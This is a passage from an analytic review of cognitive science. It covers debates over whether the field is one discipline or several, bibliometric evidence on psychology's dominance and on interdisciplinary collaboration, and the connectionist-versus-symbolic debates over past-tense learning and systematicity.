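Collins sounded more ambitious in 1977, when he introduced the first issue of the journal *Cognitive Science*. Rick Dale, who became its editor in 2021, quotes him in the Cognitive Science Society's *Welcome address from the incoming Executive Editor of the Cognitive Science Journal*. Collins wanted to pass on the excitement of a "paradigm shift in the study of cognition", which he credited to a "synthesis of artificial intelligence, psychology, and linguistics". Coltheart reproduces his warning that the editors would probably reject work that "belongs exclusively to one of the established disciplines rather than to cognitive science". Even an excellent description of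 an intelligent program would be unsuitable if it gave no insight into how people think.

Someone who writes such a rule already regards cognitive science as distinct from the disciplines that contribute to it. But the rule is about how disciplines are mixed within each paper. A linguist and a psychologist could satisfy it with one paper, and a psychologist and a programmer with another, even if the two papers had no theory in common.

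Other early texts support both readings. Dellantonio and Pastore trace the idea of a single discipline to Hugh Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a chemist who had turned to artificial intelligence. In 1973 he wrote about the "cognitive sciences", then added that the singular might be better because of the "ultimate impossibility of viewing any of these subjects in isolation". Norman's own group was already writing about a possible new field in 1975.

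According to dblp's *Cognitive Science, Volume 4*, the January 1980 issue contained Collins's editorial on the journal's wider scope and essays by Herbert Simon and the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird. Simon thought that existing disciplines had recognised some shared concerns, and denied that cognitive science was really a new discipline. Johnson-Laird thought that none of those disciplines would explain the mind alone, and that understanding it would take a new science based only partly on them.

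Gray (2019), in *Welcome to Cognitive Science*, argues that because the editors have called the journal multidisciplinary on its cover since its founding, it makes no sense to accuse them of failure for being what they say they are. The subtitle did include the word in 1977. But Collins wrote about a synthesis in the same issue, so the founders evidently didn't use "multidisciplinary" in the narrow sense that excludes "interdisciplinary", and the subtitle can't settle what they wanted.

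Even the commentators who defended the field in 2019 disagreed about its origins. Cooper says only that integration was never the intention of "many early researchers". Bender thinks the founders did want to turn their different perspectives into one coherent science of the mind. Goel's *A Cognitive Reformation* (2019) describes a field that started as multidisciplinary and aimed to become interdisciplinary. Núñez and colleagues give much the same account in their reply, *For the Sciences They Are A‐Changin’* (2020).

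The documents deserve more weight than the memories, though both may be biased, since the editor of a new journal has a motive to promise a paradigm shift and a founder under criticism has an equal motive to deny expecting one. The documents suggest that all the founders wanted the disciplines to exchange ideas, and that some also hoped for a single science while others didn't or had never considered it. If so, Núñez and colleagues are wrong to attribute one plan to the whole field, and Gentner goes too far in saying the field was never meant to have a unified framework.

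### Six languages and one problem

Gentner's main argument, which doesn't depend on what anyone intended, is an analogy between cognitive scientists and speakers of six languages who meet to solve a common problem. She thinks the languages are unlikely to merge into a creole, as Rosenbloom and Forbus foresee. She has the more modest expectation that each person will learn one or two of the other languages well enough to find out what their speakers know. The most useful conversations will involve two languages, or three at most, and nobody can predict which ones will be productive. Occasionally a group will make enough progress to start a new subfield. Disagreements also help, for instance when psychologists discover that linguists have been making the opposite assumption.

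Gentner's evidence is how the field treated newcomers. In the 1980s connectionists began to model cognition with networks of simple units that learn by adjusting the strengths of their connections. Most cognitive scientists then took representations to be symbolic, but the journal and the conference accepted connectionist papers anyway. Both sides published scathing dismissals of each other, and the field ended up with a broader idea of what a representation could be. Gentner thinks this would not have happened if cognitive scientists had settled on a fixed framework early. She thinks the same is true of embodied cognition, the idea that the body as well as the mind shapes thinking.

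This may overstate how much agreement harms a field. Physicists had a settled framework in Newton's laws and still replaced it, so a field that settles early may only be slower to change. Gentner's pluralism also has a limit, since she says cognitive science keeps its core commitment to representation and processing. Part of her disagreement with Núñez and colleagues is therefore about how loose a shared theory can become before it stops counting as one.

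Bender goes further and doubts that the field needs a core that everyone accepts. She would settle for a family resemblance, in which assumptions, theories and methods overlap without all having one thing in common. Her example is finger counting. Someone who counts on their fingers represents numbers, uses the body, and shifts part of the work outside the head. A researcher who studied only one of these aspects would miss much of how children learn to count.

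Cooper thinks Núñez and colleagues were wrong to judge cognitive science by Lakatos's test, because the test doesn't suit an entire discipline and cognitive science contains several research traditions. A research programme in Lakatos's sense has one hard core, whereas a discipline usually has room for several programmes. American psychologists in 1960 included behaviourists, psychoanalysts and mental testers, who shared no core, and nobody concludes that psychology wasn't a discipline. It makes more sense to test each tradition separately by whether its predictions are coming true. One tradition could then fail without cognitive science failing too. But Cooper's point doesn't explain why these traditions belong together, whereas psychologists of every school at least had the same departments and degrees.

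### Why departments might sensibly differ

Schunn bases his defence of specialised departments on Simon's idea of bounded rationality, which holds that anyone making decisions can take in and process only so much information. He thinks the same limit applies to a whole department.

A department's specialism may also depend on disputes within the parent disciplines. Psychologists who think much of the mind is innate are natural partners for linguists, while those who emphasise learning from experience have more in common with computer scientists. Schunn predicts that departments will become more alike as the disciplines settle such disputes, which is one of the few pluralist claims that someone could check in twenty years.

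He also compares cognitive science to farming. When farmers across a large region all plant the same crop, a single blight can wipe it out, and a flaw that every department shared could do similar damage to cognitive science. This is a good argument for variety, but it also counts against the field as it stands, because psychologists are over-represented in the departments that train its doctoral students. If a method that psychologists rely on turned out to be unsound, much of the field would suffer at once.

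The philosophical case for pluralism is older than this dispute. In *The possibility of a pluralist cognitive science*, Dale (2008) argued that it is unrealistic to expect a single framework for all of cognition, because the field's goals and subject matter are so varied. Different perspectives have succeeded in different, loosely connected areas, and a pluralist, in his account, looks for ways to integrate them rather than leaving researchers to work in isolation.

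Symbolic dynamics is one such attempt. Some researchers describe thinking as operations on symbols, and others as continuous change, like the motion of a pendulum. Symbolic dynamics divides the possible states of a continuously changing system into regions and gives each region a symbol, so the system's path produces a string of symbols. Neither description replaces the other, but a discovery about the path now has consequences for the string.

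### Thriving by other measures

McShane and colleagues argue that Núñez and colleagues used criteria that don't reflect the true nature of the field. Robert French, in *Missing the Forest for the Trees*, grants that the cognitive science of the late 1970s has met its "demise" but thinks a different, healthy one has replaced it. His definition, which Coltheart quotes, requires only that people in several fields discuss with each other how cognition comes about. It doesn't specify which fields, so the shortage of anthropologists doesn't count as a failure.

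It is a hard definition to fail, though. A linguist and a neuroscientist who discuss memory over lunch would satisfy it.

Dale reported in his Cognitive Science Society address that submissions to the journal had risen from about 280 in 2014 to well over 400 in 2020. But a journal of cognitive psychology could have grown just as fast, so the increase doesn't show that the mixture of disciplines is thriving. Goldstone sets a more demanding standard than growth in *Becoming cognitive science*. He thinks the field can succeed without an agreed core if it inspires "distant, deep, and transformative connections between pairs of fields".

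### Where pluralists agree with the critics

Gentner agrees with Núñez and colleagues about psychology, whose dominance she considers the real threat to the field. Gentner (2010) projected that psychologists would achieve "total dominion" by 2038 if their share of authors kept growing, though by 2019 she thought the share might have levelled off. She compares disciplines to languages, and if progress comes from conversations between them, there will be less progress when most researchers speak the same language. Psychologists would also lose, because contact with other disciplines made it acceptable for them to propose theories of internal mental structures and build elaborate computer models. Cooper is particularly concerned that computational methods are in decline.

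Besides changes to reviewing, Gentner wants conference organisers to invite symposia from a wide range of disciplines, and the programme committee to count breadth in a proposal's favour. She admits that some of the imbalance is out of the Society's control. Few philosophers have ever wanted to take part directly, and many AI researchers now work in industry on projects that don't require them to think about the nature of cognition.

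Dale acted on similar concerns when he became editor. He announced that two philosophers, two anthropologists and two psychologists who were also cognitive neuroscientists would join the editorial board. He also introduced double-blind review, partly to encourage submissions from a wider range of disciplines.

Goel thinks the mixture of disciplines matters because it can produce new ideas, models and methods. He bases his recommendations for reform partly on the Society's 2019 meeting, which was an attempt to reopen cognitive science to its minority disciplines. A conference is a practical place to start because its organisers can change the programme within a year, though they have no control over how a philosopher's home department decides on tenure.

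Coltheart also calls the field multidisciplinary, but he would replace the hexagon with a wheel that has cognitive psychology as its hub. If AI researchers and linguists build a better predictive-text system for mobile phones, he argues, they have combined two disciplines without necessarily learning anything about how people read. He challenges his opponents to name any work in cognitive science that doesn't draw on findings from cognitive psychology. Chomsky's 1956 paper on grammar is a candidate, because its argument rests on the structure of English sentences. Coltheart could reply that the paper was only linguistics, but he would then be excluding one of cognitive science's founding documents.

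### What would count as failure

Unless pluralists say what failure would look like, they can call any outcome a success. They can credit the conversation between disciplines if the disciplines combine, and praise the field's diversity if they don't. Gentner names one kind of failure, domination by a single discipline, but disciplines can be evenly balanced and still ignore one another.

In *From cognitive science to the mind sciences*, Piccinini supports interdisciplinary work but has stopped using the name "cognitive science", because he sees several sciences of the mind and none that corresponds to it. Most pluralists want to avoid that conclusion. Schunn agrees that the plural "cognitive sciences" might be more accurate, but he takes the surviving conferences, journals and training programmes as basic proof that the discipline exists. He and Piccinini hardly differ about the facts and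 disagree only about whether shared institutions are enough to make a discipline.

We can better distinguish pluralism from mere coexistence by asking what collaboration contributes. In *Explanations in Cognitive Science*, Milkowski and Hohol (2021) suggest that the field might have exhausted its potential if collaboration between disciplines stopped being essential to successful explanations. Disciplines that merely coexist would fail this test, since psychologists, for example, could explain just as much if linguists stopped publishing.

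Researchers can pass the test without a joint theory. According to *Integration Without Integrated Models*, cognitive scientists often can't merge their models because each model depends on different simplifications. For example, a model of word recognition might ignore the limits of memory, while a model of memory might treat all words as equally easy to recognise. No single model can contain both assumptions. But a researcher who knows where each simplification fails can use the first model to explain why a reader struggles with rare words and the second to explain why the same reader struggles with long sentences.

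Collins's 1977 rule is a simpler test, and it comes from a founder whom the pluralists cite. He expected the editors to reject papers that belonged to a single discipline. By Coltheart's count, 41% of the papers in the journal's 2021 volume drew on only one, so under that rule the editors should have rejected them, even if they were excellent. The rest passed, but some might still fail the test that Milkowski and Hohol propose, because a paper can draw on a second discipline without needing it.

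## What authorship, citation and collaboration data show

Bibliometrics measures a field through its publications, authors, citations and co-authorships. These records cannot establish whether a paper that combines two disciplines needed both. Studies of authorship and citation in cognitive science mostly find that psychology dominates, while studies of collaboration mostly find that disciplines mix, and both findings could be right.

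### Who writes the papers

In a 1998 study, Schunn and colleagues recorded the first author's department for 221 articles from *Cognitive Science*, drawn from three five-year periods between 1977 and 1995. Psychologists and computer scientists wrote most of the articles in every period, and their shares did not change significantly. They found a shift when they extended the series to 2002. Computer scientists made up 41% of first authors at the start, and psychologists made up 64% at the end, although the 64% figure comes from a single year's issues. Linguists, philosophers and neuroscientists each averaged less than 5%.

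The journal printed only the first author's department, so its data could have missed other disciplines among the later authors. To check, Schunn and colleagues recorded the first four authors on papers from the Society's conferences from 1994 to 1996. The mix of disciplines was nearly the same in every position, except that there were slightly more neuroscientists among third and fourth authors.

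Gentner counted authors in the first two issues of 1978, 1988, 1998 and 2008. The share who were psychologists rose from about a quarter to over half, and the projection of "total dominion" by 2038 is based on this trend. The sample is small. Early issues had three to five papers each, so a single paper in a two-issue sample could move a discipline's share by ten percentage points or more.

Cooper had much more data because he used the disciplines that authors selected when submitting papers to the journal from August 2002 onwards. Gentner reports Cooper's finding that authors selected psychology for 78.0% of submissions in 2002–2006 and 70.7% in 2015–2019. AI and computer science fell from 25.3% to 11.6%. Linguistics rose from 21.3% to 25.2%, though much of the gain was in psycholinguistics, which could equally count as psychology.

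The three shares for 2002–2006 add up to 124.6% because authors could select more than one discipline. For example, a submission presenting a computer model of how children learn grammar might count towards all three. By 2015–2019 the total had fallen to 107.5%, possibly because fewer submissions combined these disciplines.

*The Import and Export of Cognitive Science* (Goldstone and Leydesdorff, 2006) gives a much lower figure for psychology, 51% of submissions in 2005. Here too, submitting authors could select several fields. If both figures were right and the journal received similar numbers of papers each year, psychology's share would have averaged about 85% in the other years of Cooper's first period, which includes 2005. It seems more likely that the two studies grouped the authors' choices differently, but in that case neither figure is a safe estimate of how many submissions came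 from psychologists.

| Study | What it counted | Years | Psychology's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentner | Authors in two issues a decade | 1978 and 2008 | About 25%, then over 50% |
| Schunn and colleagues | First authors' departments | 2002 | 64% |
| Goldstone and Leydesdorff | Fields selected for submissions | 2005 | 51% |
| Cooper | Disciplines selected for submissions | 2002–06 and 2015–19 | 78.0%, then 70.7% |
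| Abburu and Mukherjee | First authors' departments in *Cognitive Science* and *Cognition* | 2012–22 | 57% |

The mix of disciplines also varies by journal. Schunn and colleagues found that in 1996 and 1997, psychologists were 69% of first authors in *Cognition*, where no computer scientists appeared. In *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which covers a wider area, 37% of first authors were psychologists, 26% were neuroscientists and 11% were philosophers.

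Psychology's size may explain less of the imbalance than Bender's comparison of membership lists suggests. Schunn and colleagues searched library databases for work from 1990 to 1995 and found that philosophers had produced about as many articles, books and conference papers as psychologists. Linguists had produced fewer articles and books than psychologists, but over 25% more conference papers. Much of the philosophy was unrelated to the mind. But neuroscience, whose main conference attracted about 40,000 people, was big enough to supply more than a few per cent of the authors.

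Schunn and colleagues also doubted that editors and organisers had kept the other disciplines out. One of them, who chaired the 2002 conference, reported that psychology dominated it despite many attempts to include other disciplines. This is an organiser's own account, and it doesn't fully address Gentner's complaint, which was about the reviewers.

The 57% in the last row of the table is close to what the same method gives for a psychology journal. Abburu and Mukherjee applied it to *Psychological Science*, the main journal of the Association for Psychological Science, and found that 59% of first authors came from psychology departments. The share is this low even for a psychology journal partly because they did not count departments with mixed names, such as "Psychological and Brain Sciences", as psychology.

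They also compared the ten most common keywords in the two cognitive science journals with the ten most common in *Psychological Science* and another general psychology journal. Eight keywords were on both lists. The other two were "computational modelling" and "language acquisition" in the cognitive science journals, and "motivation" and "learning" in the psychology journals. The overlap suggests that cognitive scientists and psychologists study similar topics and differ more in their methods, but it is limited evidence because the top ten made up only about 6% of all keywords in the cognitive science journals.

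A count by subject category makes psychology look much smaller. *What Does the Bibliometrics of an Interdisciplinary Field Tell Us?* covers 4,711 publications listed in the Web of Science database up to 2017. About two-thirds were in social science, and 41% of those were in psychology, or roughly 27% of the total. Such categories are unreliable, however. Leydesdorff and Goldstone (2012), in *Interdisciplinarity at the Journal and Specialty Level*, point out that the database files *Cognitive Science* under experimental psychology, but *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, which covers the same field, under neuroscience and behavioural science as well.

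### What authors cite and who cites them

Schunn and colleagues sorted 5,349 references by discipline, drawn from nine years of the journal *Cognitive Science* between 1977 and 1995. On average, 37% were to psychology, 25% to computer science and 12% to linguistics. Linguists wrote only about 2% of the articles, so cognitive scientists were reading a good deal of linguistics by people who did not write for the journal.

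Linguists seem to have paid less attention in return. Schunn and colleagues checked three years of *Linguistic Inquiry*, a leading linguistics journal, and found no citations of *Cognitive Science*, whereas authors in *Psychological Review* cited it regularly. Linguists who published in *Cognitive Science* could not count on other linguists noticing their work, which gave them a reason to publish elsewhere.

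Whether an article's references look multidisciplinary depends on what share of them a discipline must supply to count as an influence. When Schunn and colleagues required at least a quarter, slightly fewer than half of the articles had more than one influence. When they lowered the threshold to 5%, almost all did. Neither proportion changed between 1977 and 1995.

Goldstone and Leydesdorff distinguished the journal's imports (the work its authors cite) from its exports (the citations it receives from other journals). They used citation records for 2004 and grouped journals with similar citation patterns. The groups differed slightly between imports and exports, so the rows below match only approximately.

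| Group of journals | Citations from *Cognitive Science* | Citations to *Cognitive Science* |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive and experimental psychology | 540 | 295 |
| Neuroscience and general science | 328 | 130 |
| Computer science and AI | 75 | 429 |
| Social, developmental and educational research | 147 | 259 |
| Total | 1,090 | 1,113 |

Half of the journal's imports (the work it cited) came from cognitive and experimental psychology, and only 7% from computer science and AI. But computer science and AI supplied 39% of its exports (the citations it received), more than any other group. Computer scientists were evidently still reading the journal in 2004, even though its authors seldom cited them. One year is limited evidence, because the journal's readership fluctuates, for instance when another discipline publishes a special issue. Núñez and colleagues later found that computer science journals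 no longer appeared in the journal's citation links.

Goldstone and Leydesdorff also measured how well the journal connects other journals. They used betweenness, the share of the shortest citation chains between pairs of other journals that run through a given journal. *Cognitive Science* had a betweenness of 30.3%, compared with 5.1% for the next highest, the *Annual Review of Psychology*, and an average of 0.61%. Goldstone and Leydesdorff acknowledge that the comparison favours *Cognitive Science*, because the network contained only journals that had cited it. Even so, a journal written mostly by psychologists can be where computer scientists and educational researchers learn about psychology.

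Leydesdorff and Goldstone then tracked what the journal cited, using 904 documents from 1980 to 2011 and the 218 journals those documents cited most. They used factor analysis to group journals that the same articles tend to cite. Each journal gets a loading on each group, usually between −1 and 1. A high loading means that articles citing that journal also tend to cite the others in the group.

In 1985–88 *Cognitive Science* did not fit any group well. Its only notable positive loading was 0.111, on a group of language journals, and its loadings on experimental psychology and formal linguistics were negative. By 1995–98 authors were citing it along with journals from four of the five groups: cognitive psychology, child development, language, and computation and philosophy. In 2005–08 its main loading was on cognitive psychology. Leydesdorff and Goldstone concluded that the journal had built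 an interdisciplinary space in the 1980s, developed it in the 1990s and returned to cognitive psychology in the 2000s.

The evidence for the last step is weak. The loading on cognitive psychology in 2005–08 was only 0.210, and the five groups together accounted for 18.6% of the variation in what articles cited, down from 28.5% a decade earlier. Leydesdorff and Goldstone turned to factor analysis because their maps and flow diagrams were inconclusive. They also suggest that psychology had become more open to neuroscience and other fields. If so, the journal might have become part of psychology without narrowing its interests much.

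Their comparison with AI gave a clearer result. The journals cited most in *Cognitive Science* and *Artificial Intelligence* in 2011 formed two separate clusters, with only the general journal *Science* in common. AI researchers had formed a speciality with its own journals, departments and conferences by the late 1980s.

### Who works with whom

For every multi-author paper at the Society's conference in 1994 and 1995, Schunn and colleagues asked the authors what each of them had trained in. They got answers for about 60% of the papers. Of these, 47% in 1994 and 57% in 1995 had authors from different disciplines. Almost all the mixed teams included a cognitive psychologist or a computer scientist. In every discipline except cognitive psychology, researchers worked with people from other disciplines at least as often as with one another.

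Mixed teams were no more likely than single-discipline teams to have published their 1995 work elsewhere about three years later (61% compared with 63%). But 45% of people in mixed teams said that their co-authors often came up with alternative hypotheses, compared with 28% in single-discipline teams, and 56% said that they challenged each other's ideas, compared with 39%. These differences roughly fit Gentner's analogy with speakers of several languages, though they are based on collaborators' own reports.

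A team's composition can also understate how far disciplines have integrated. Schunn and colleagues found that, in the 1995 papers, authors from a single discipline combined simulations with experimental data about as often as mixed teams did. Psychologists had begun to write their own simulations, and computer scientists were using psychologists' data but not yet running their own experiments.

### How a journal can become more psychological and more mixed

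Another approach is to compare the journals in which co-authors have already published, rather than their training or departments. *Entropy in Science of Science* (2025) describes a 2015 study in which Bhat and colleagues did this for about 8 million articles and found that moderately interdisciplinary work attracted the most citations.

Their measure of how much two co-authors differ is called Jensen-Shannon divergence. It is based on entropy, the quantity in Shannon's theory of information. If an author has published a proportion pᵢ of their papers in each journal i, the entropy of their record is

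H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

An author who always publishes in the same journal has an entropy of 0, and one who divides their papers equally between two journals has an entropy of 1. To compare authors P and Q, one averages their proportions to get a combined record M and calculates

D = H(M) − ½[H(P) + H(Q)]

The result is 0 if their records are identical and 1 if they have no journal in common.

Suppose Ana has published only in a psychology journal and Ben only in a computing journal, so each has an entropy of 0. If they write a paper together, their combined record is half psychology and half computing, with an entropy of 1, so D = 1. If Ana instead writes with Carl, who has also published only in the psychology journal, D = 0. A journal might publish four papers a year, each by two authors as specialised as these three.

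| Year | Teams | Psychologists among the authors | Average D |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Two pairs of psychologists, two pairs of computer scientists | 4 of 8 | 0 |
| Second | Two pairs of psychologists, two pairs with one of each | 6 of 8 | 0.5 |

Psychologists rose from half of the authors in the first year to three-quarters in the second, so a count of departments would correctly show the journal becoming less balanced. But collaboration across disciplines also increased, from no teams in the first year to half of them in the second.

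Bergmann and colleagues (2017) applied this kind of measure to *Cognitive Science* and found that its co-authors had more varied publishing histories than those of about 80% of journals in the social and natural sciences (cited in Oey, DeStefano and colleagues, 2020, *Formalizing Interdisciplinary Collaboration in the CogSci Community*).

This is good evidence that the journal's teams are unusually varied, but not necessarily that they cross disciplines. The measure is based on journals and doesn't account for the discipline each belongs to. A psychologist who publishes only in a vision journal and another who publishes only in a memory journal would get the maximum score of 1. Psychology has many specialised journals, so some of the variety could come from within psychology.

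### Two decades of co-authors

Oey and colleagues collected 11,553 papers and abstracts from the Society's conferences between 2000 and 2019. For comparison, they used 22,504 abstracts from the Vision Sciences Society, whose members work on a narrower subject. For each year, they drew a network linking people who wrote a paper or abstract together.

Cognitive scientists had a wider range of co-authors than vision scientists throughout the period, in that the same pair less often wrote several papers together in a year. Their network also became less cliquish, as two people who had each written with the same researcher became less likely to have written with each other. The largest connected group of authors grew, but it grew among vision scientists too. Oey and colleagues also note that cliquishness could have fallen simply because people were publishing more papers at each conference.

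To find out what the authors worked on, Oey and colleagues used a topic model, a statistical method that finds words that tend to occur together. They specified 100 topics, measured how much of each author's writing belonged to each topic, and sorted the resulting profiles into five clusters. Between 2000 and 2019, the clusters of cognitive scientists increasingly overlapped, while those of vision scientists became slightly more distinct.

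Oey and colleagues then tested whether people with similar profiles were more likely to start writing together the following year. This was true in both societies, but the effect was weaker among cognitive scientists. Pairs who had already written together were more likely to do so again if their interests differed. The researchers took this as a sign that the core of the network is interdisciplinary, but the pattern was about as strong among vision scientists, so it is weak evidence of anything specific to cognitive science.

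Oey and colleagues concluded that cognitive science had become more interdisciplinary. But psychologists replacing linguists and computer scientists could have produced much the same topic data, because the remaining authors would have more similar interests and their clusters would overlap more. The network measures have the same weakness, since a psychologist who writes with five other psychologists counts as having a wide range of co-authors. Oey and colleagues avoided labelling disciplines in advance because such labels are unreliable, but without them the method cannot easily distinguish a mix of disciplines from a field dominated by one. They recommend combining it with the older methods and testing it on simulated fields whose structure is known.

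Studies that compare the content of documents also suggest more interdisciplinarity than counts of departments do. Alasehir found that cognitive science collaborates closely with most of its constituent disciplines, with balanced contributions from psychology, philosophy, linguistics and computer science. Abburu and Mukherjee cite two 2022 articles as evidence that interdisciplinarity has grown, a related one by Alasehir and Acarturk and another by Contreras Kallens, Dale and Christiansen. Coltheart's reading of the journal's 2021 volume also supported this view.

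### Which findings conflict

The authorship studies mostly agree once one allows for their dates. Psychologists' share rose from the late 1970s to the early 2000s and has since levelled off or fallen slightly. Gentner's projection assumed that the share would double again between 2008 and 2038, but neither Cooper's figures nor Abburu and Mukherjee's support that. The share is still more than half, which is far from balanced, and the field has separately lost submissions from computer scientists.

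Leydesdorff and Goldstone concluded that the field returned to psychology in the 2000s, while Oey and colleagues concluded that it became more interdisciplinary over the same years. They could both be right, because Leydesdorff and Goldstone studied what authors in a journal cited, while Oey and colleagues studied who wrote together at a conference and on what topics. As in the invented example, psychologists could have become more dominant while working with more varied partners. It is also possible that both studies detected psychology taking over the field and that Oey and colleagues misread it.

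Abburu and Mukherjee disagree with Oey and colleagues more directly, because both groups studied the conference proceedings. Abburu and Mukherjee built three networks by linking keywords that appear in the same paper. The proceedings network had the lowest density, or fraction of all possible links, which they took as a sign that the field was fragmented. Their figures suggest that the density was lower simply because the proceedings had more keywords. The average keyword had about eight links in every network, and eight is a smaller fraction of the proceedings' 8,790 keywords than of the psychology journals' 5,695. The lower density therefore gives no reason to reject Oey and colleagues' finding.

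The more serious uncertainty is whether the varied teams of recent years combine several disciplines or just different psychologists. The questionnaires of 1994 and 1995 asked what each co-author had trained in. If a repeat survey found that well over half of the teams now combined disciplines, the pluralists would have their best evidence yet. A much lower figure would suggest that psychologists had mostly been finding new co-authors within psychology.

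## How rival theories of cognition ended agreement on one framework

In the mid-1970s, most cognitive scientists agreed, at least in outline, that thinking consists of rule-governed operations on symbols. Twenty years later, a researcher could reject the rules, the symbols or even the idea of representation and still belong to the field. Counts of authors and citations can't show whether cognitive scientists still agree about what thinking is.

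### Newell's complaint

Allen Newell had done as much as anyone to establish the computational theory, but the research it inspired worried him. In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, his commentary on the papers at a psychology symposium at Carnegie-Mellon, Newell (1972) praised every paper but admitted that he could not put them together. In a few minutes he had listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were investigating, from mental rotation to the moon illusion. He also listed 24 either-or questions they asked about such phenomena, including whether the mind processes information serially or in parallel.

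Newell thought psychology's questions only piled up, although psychologists behaved as if each experiment could settle one, as in the game of twenty questions. For example, people who hear different items in each ear find it easier to report all the items from one ear and then all those from the other than to report them in pairs. Psychologists had written hundreds of papers about this, and *Science* had just published another explanation.

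Allen Newell thought the problem was that people can do the same task by different methods, so an experimenter who averages over the methods may measure something that doesn't exist. For example, David Klahr had timed people as they said how many dots were in a small group, and each extra dot seemed to take 66 milliseconds. When Klahr looked at a single subject and left out the trials with eye movements, the figure fell to 25 milliseconds.

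Newell and nearly everyone else at the symposium still thought that people were information processors. But this view ruled out very little, so psychologists could devise a separate model for each task. Newell suggested building models complete enough to perform the experimental task, concentrating many studies on one complex activity such as chess, or writing a single program that could do many tasks.

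### How a network learned "gave" and "wept"

Connectionists, who model cognition with networks of simple units, questioned the rules themselves. Several met at UCSD in June 1979, and according to Abrahamsen and Bechtel, they included neuroscientists, psychologists, AI researchers, mathematicians and engineers. A research group then formed around the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland. It published two volumes in 1986, including a chapter on English verbs.

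The way children acquire the past tense seemed to prove that they learn rules. Young children say "came" and "went" correctly, then start saying "comed" and "goed", which they can't have copied from adults, and eventually recover the right forms. They also say "ricked" if an experimenter teaches them an invented verb, "rick". Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, argued that a speaker's behaviour can follow a rule even if the speaker's mind contains no explicit statement of it. They compared this to a honeycomb, whose regular pattern results from balls of wax pressing on one another.

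They illustrated the idea with a network of eight input units and eight output units. Each input pattern switches on one unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The output should repeat the first two and swap 7 and 8, except that 1, 4, 7 should stay the same. Each output unit adds up the strengths of its connections from the active inputs and, in a simplified version, turns on if the total is above zero. For example, output unit 7 could have a connection of −10 from input 7, +10 from input 8, +6 from each of inputs 1 and 4, and 0 from the rest.

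| Active inputs | Total at output 7 | Output 7 | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8 | +10 | On | Regular |
| 2, 5, 7 | −10 | Off | Regular |
| 1, 5, 7 | 6 − 10 = −4 | Off | Regular |
| 1, 4, 7 | 6 + 6 − 10 = +2 | On | Exception |

These connection strengths are invented, but Rumelhart and McClelland's trained network also handled the exception through strong positive connections from units 1 and 4. The same few connections produce both the regular answers and the exception, and no single connection represents the rule.

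The verb network had 460 input units and 460 output units, each standing for a short pattern of sound features, such as a stop consonant followed by a vowel and then a nasal. All connections started at zero. If an output unit stayed off when it should have come on, the program strengthened that unit's connections from the active inputs by one step and lowered the unit's threshold. It did the reverse if a unit came on when it should have stayed off.

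Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network ten times on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular. They then added 410 less common verbs, most of them regular, and trained it on the whole set another 190 times. The network did well on the first ten verbs, but after the regular ones were added it began to favour forms like "gived" over "gave". It recovered after about twenty rounds, and by the end it made almost no errors on any of the 420 verbs. When tested on verbs that were not in the training set, it produced both "wept" and "weeped" for "weep".

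### The reply from Pinker and Prince

In *On Language and Connectionism*, a long critique published in 1988, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince called the model a tour de force but rejected it as a theory of how children learn.

One of Pinker and Prince's objections concerned the network's score on 72 unfamiliar regular verbs. The network's only strong response was the correct form for 48 verbs, and it produced both the correct form and at least one wrong form for 12. It produced only wrong forms for six verbs and no strong response for another six, including "jump". Rumelhart and McClelland could therefore report a correct response for 60 of the 66 verbs that the network answered, while Pinker and Prince counted 24 failures out of 72. Some of the errors were unlike any that people make, such as "membled" for "mailed".

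Pinker and Prince traced such failures to the network's lack of a variable. The rule "add -ed to the stem" applies to any stem, however odd it sounds, whereas the network had learned only which sounds went with which. It also had no way to represent a word apart from its sound. "Ring" and "wring" sound the same, so it couldn't learn that one becomes "rang" and the other "wrung". But it could learn to reverse every word, turning "pit" into "tip", as easily as it could learn to copy every word, although no human language forms words by reversing them.

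Pinker and Prince also challenged the evidence from the network's childlike errors, which appeared when its vocabulary jumped from 10 verbs to 420. Rumelhart and McClelland had admitted that this jump exaggerated the change in a child's experience. Pinker and Prince sketched a program that forms rules, strengthens the frequent ones and lets them compete. It would also go through a phase of saying "speaked", so the errors couldn't show that children do without rules. In their own account, people apply a rule unless a remembered irregular form blocks it.

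Many of these objections apply to one early network. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, found that modern networks avoid most of them without simplifying the task. But a network can inflect verbs correctly and still be a poor model of how people do it. *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* (2025) reports a 2019 study by Corkery and colleagues, which found that such networks' treatment of invented verbs correlated only weakly with human judgements, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.56 for regular forms. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) trained five kinds of network on Spanish verbs and found that none generalized as people do.

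The evidence from people is mixed as well. McClelland and Patterson argue that children acquire the regular past tense gradually and that a verb's sound and meaning affect how people inflect it, as networks predict and a pure rule does not. Pinker's side found that a verb's frequency strongly affects how people produce irregular past tenses but hardly affects regular ones, which suggests two mechanisms. Seidenberg and Plaut (2014), in *Quasiregularity and Its Discontents*, concluded that it is "not clear who 'won'", although they work in the connectionist tradition. They think the debate's lasting effect was to turn attention from abstract grammar to the statistics of the language people hear.

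### The argument from systematicity

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn attacked connectionism more broadly in 1988, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They relied on the observation Fodor had used to defend his language of thought, that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They called this property systematicity. In outline, they argued:

1. Human thought is systematic.
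2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind's basic organisation has to explain it.
3. A classical theory explains it, because both thoughts contain the same parts and the same processes combine them.
4. A network either has representations with parts of this kind, and processes that respond to them, or it doesn't.
5. If it does, it is only a way of building a classical system out of units and connections.
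6. If it doesn't, it could just as well have one thought without the other, so it leaves systematicity unexplained.
7. So connectionism is either a theory of how the brain implements classical processes or an inadequate theory of thought.

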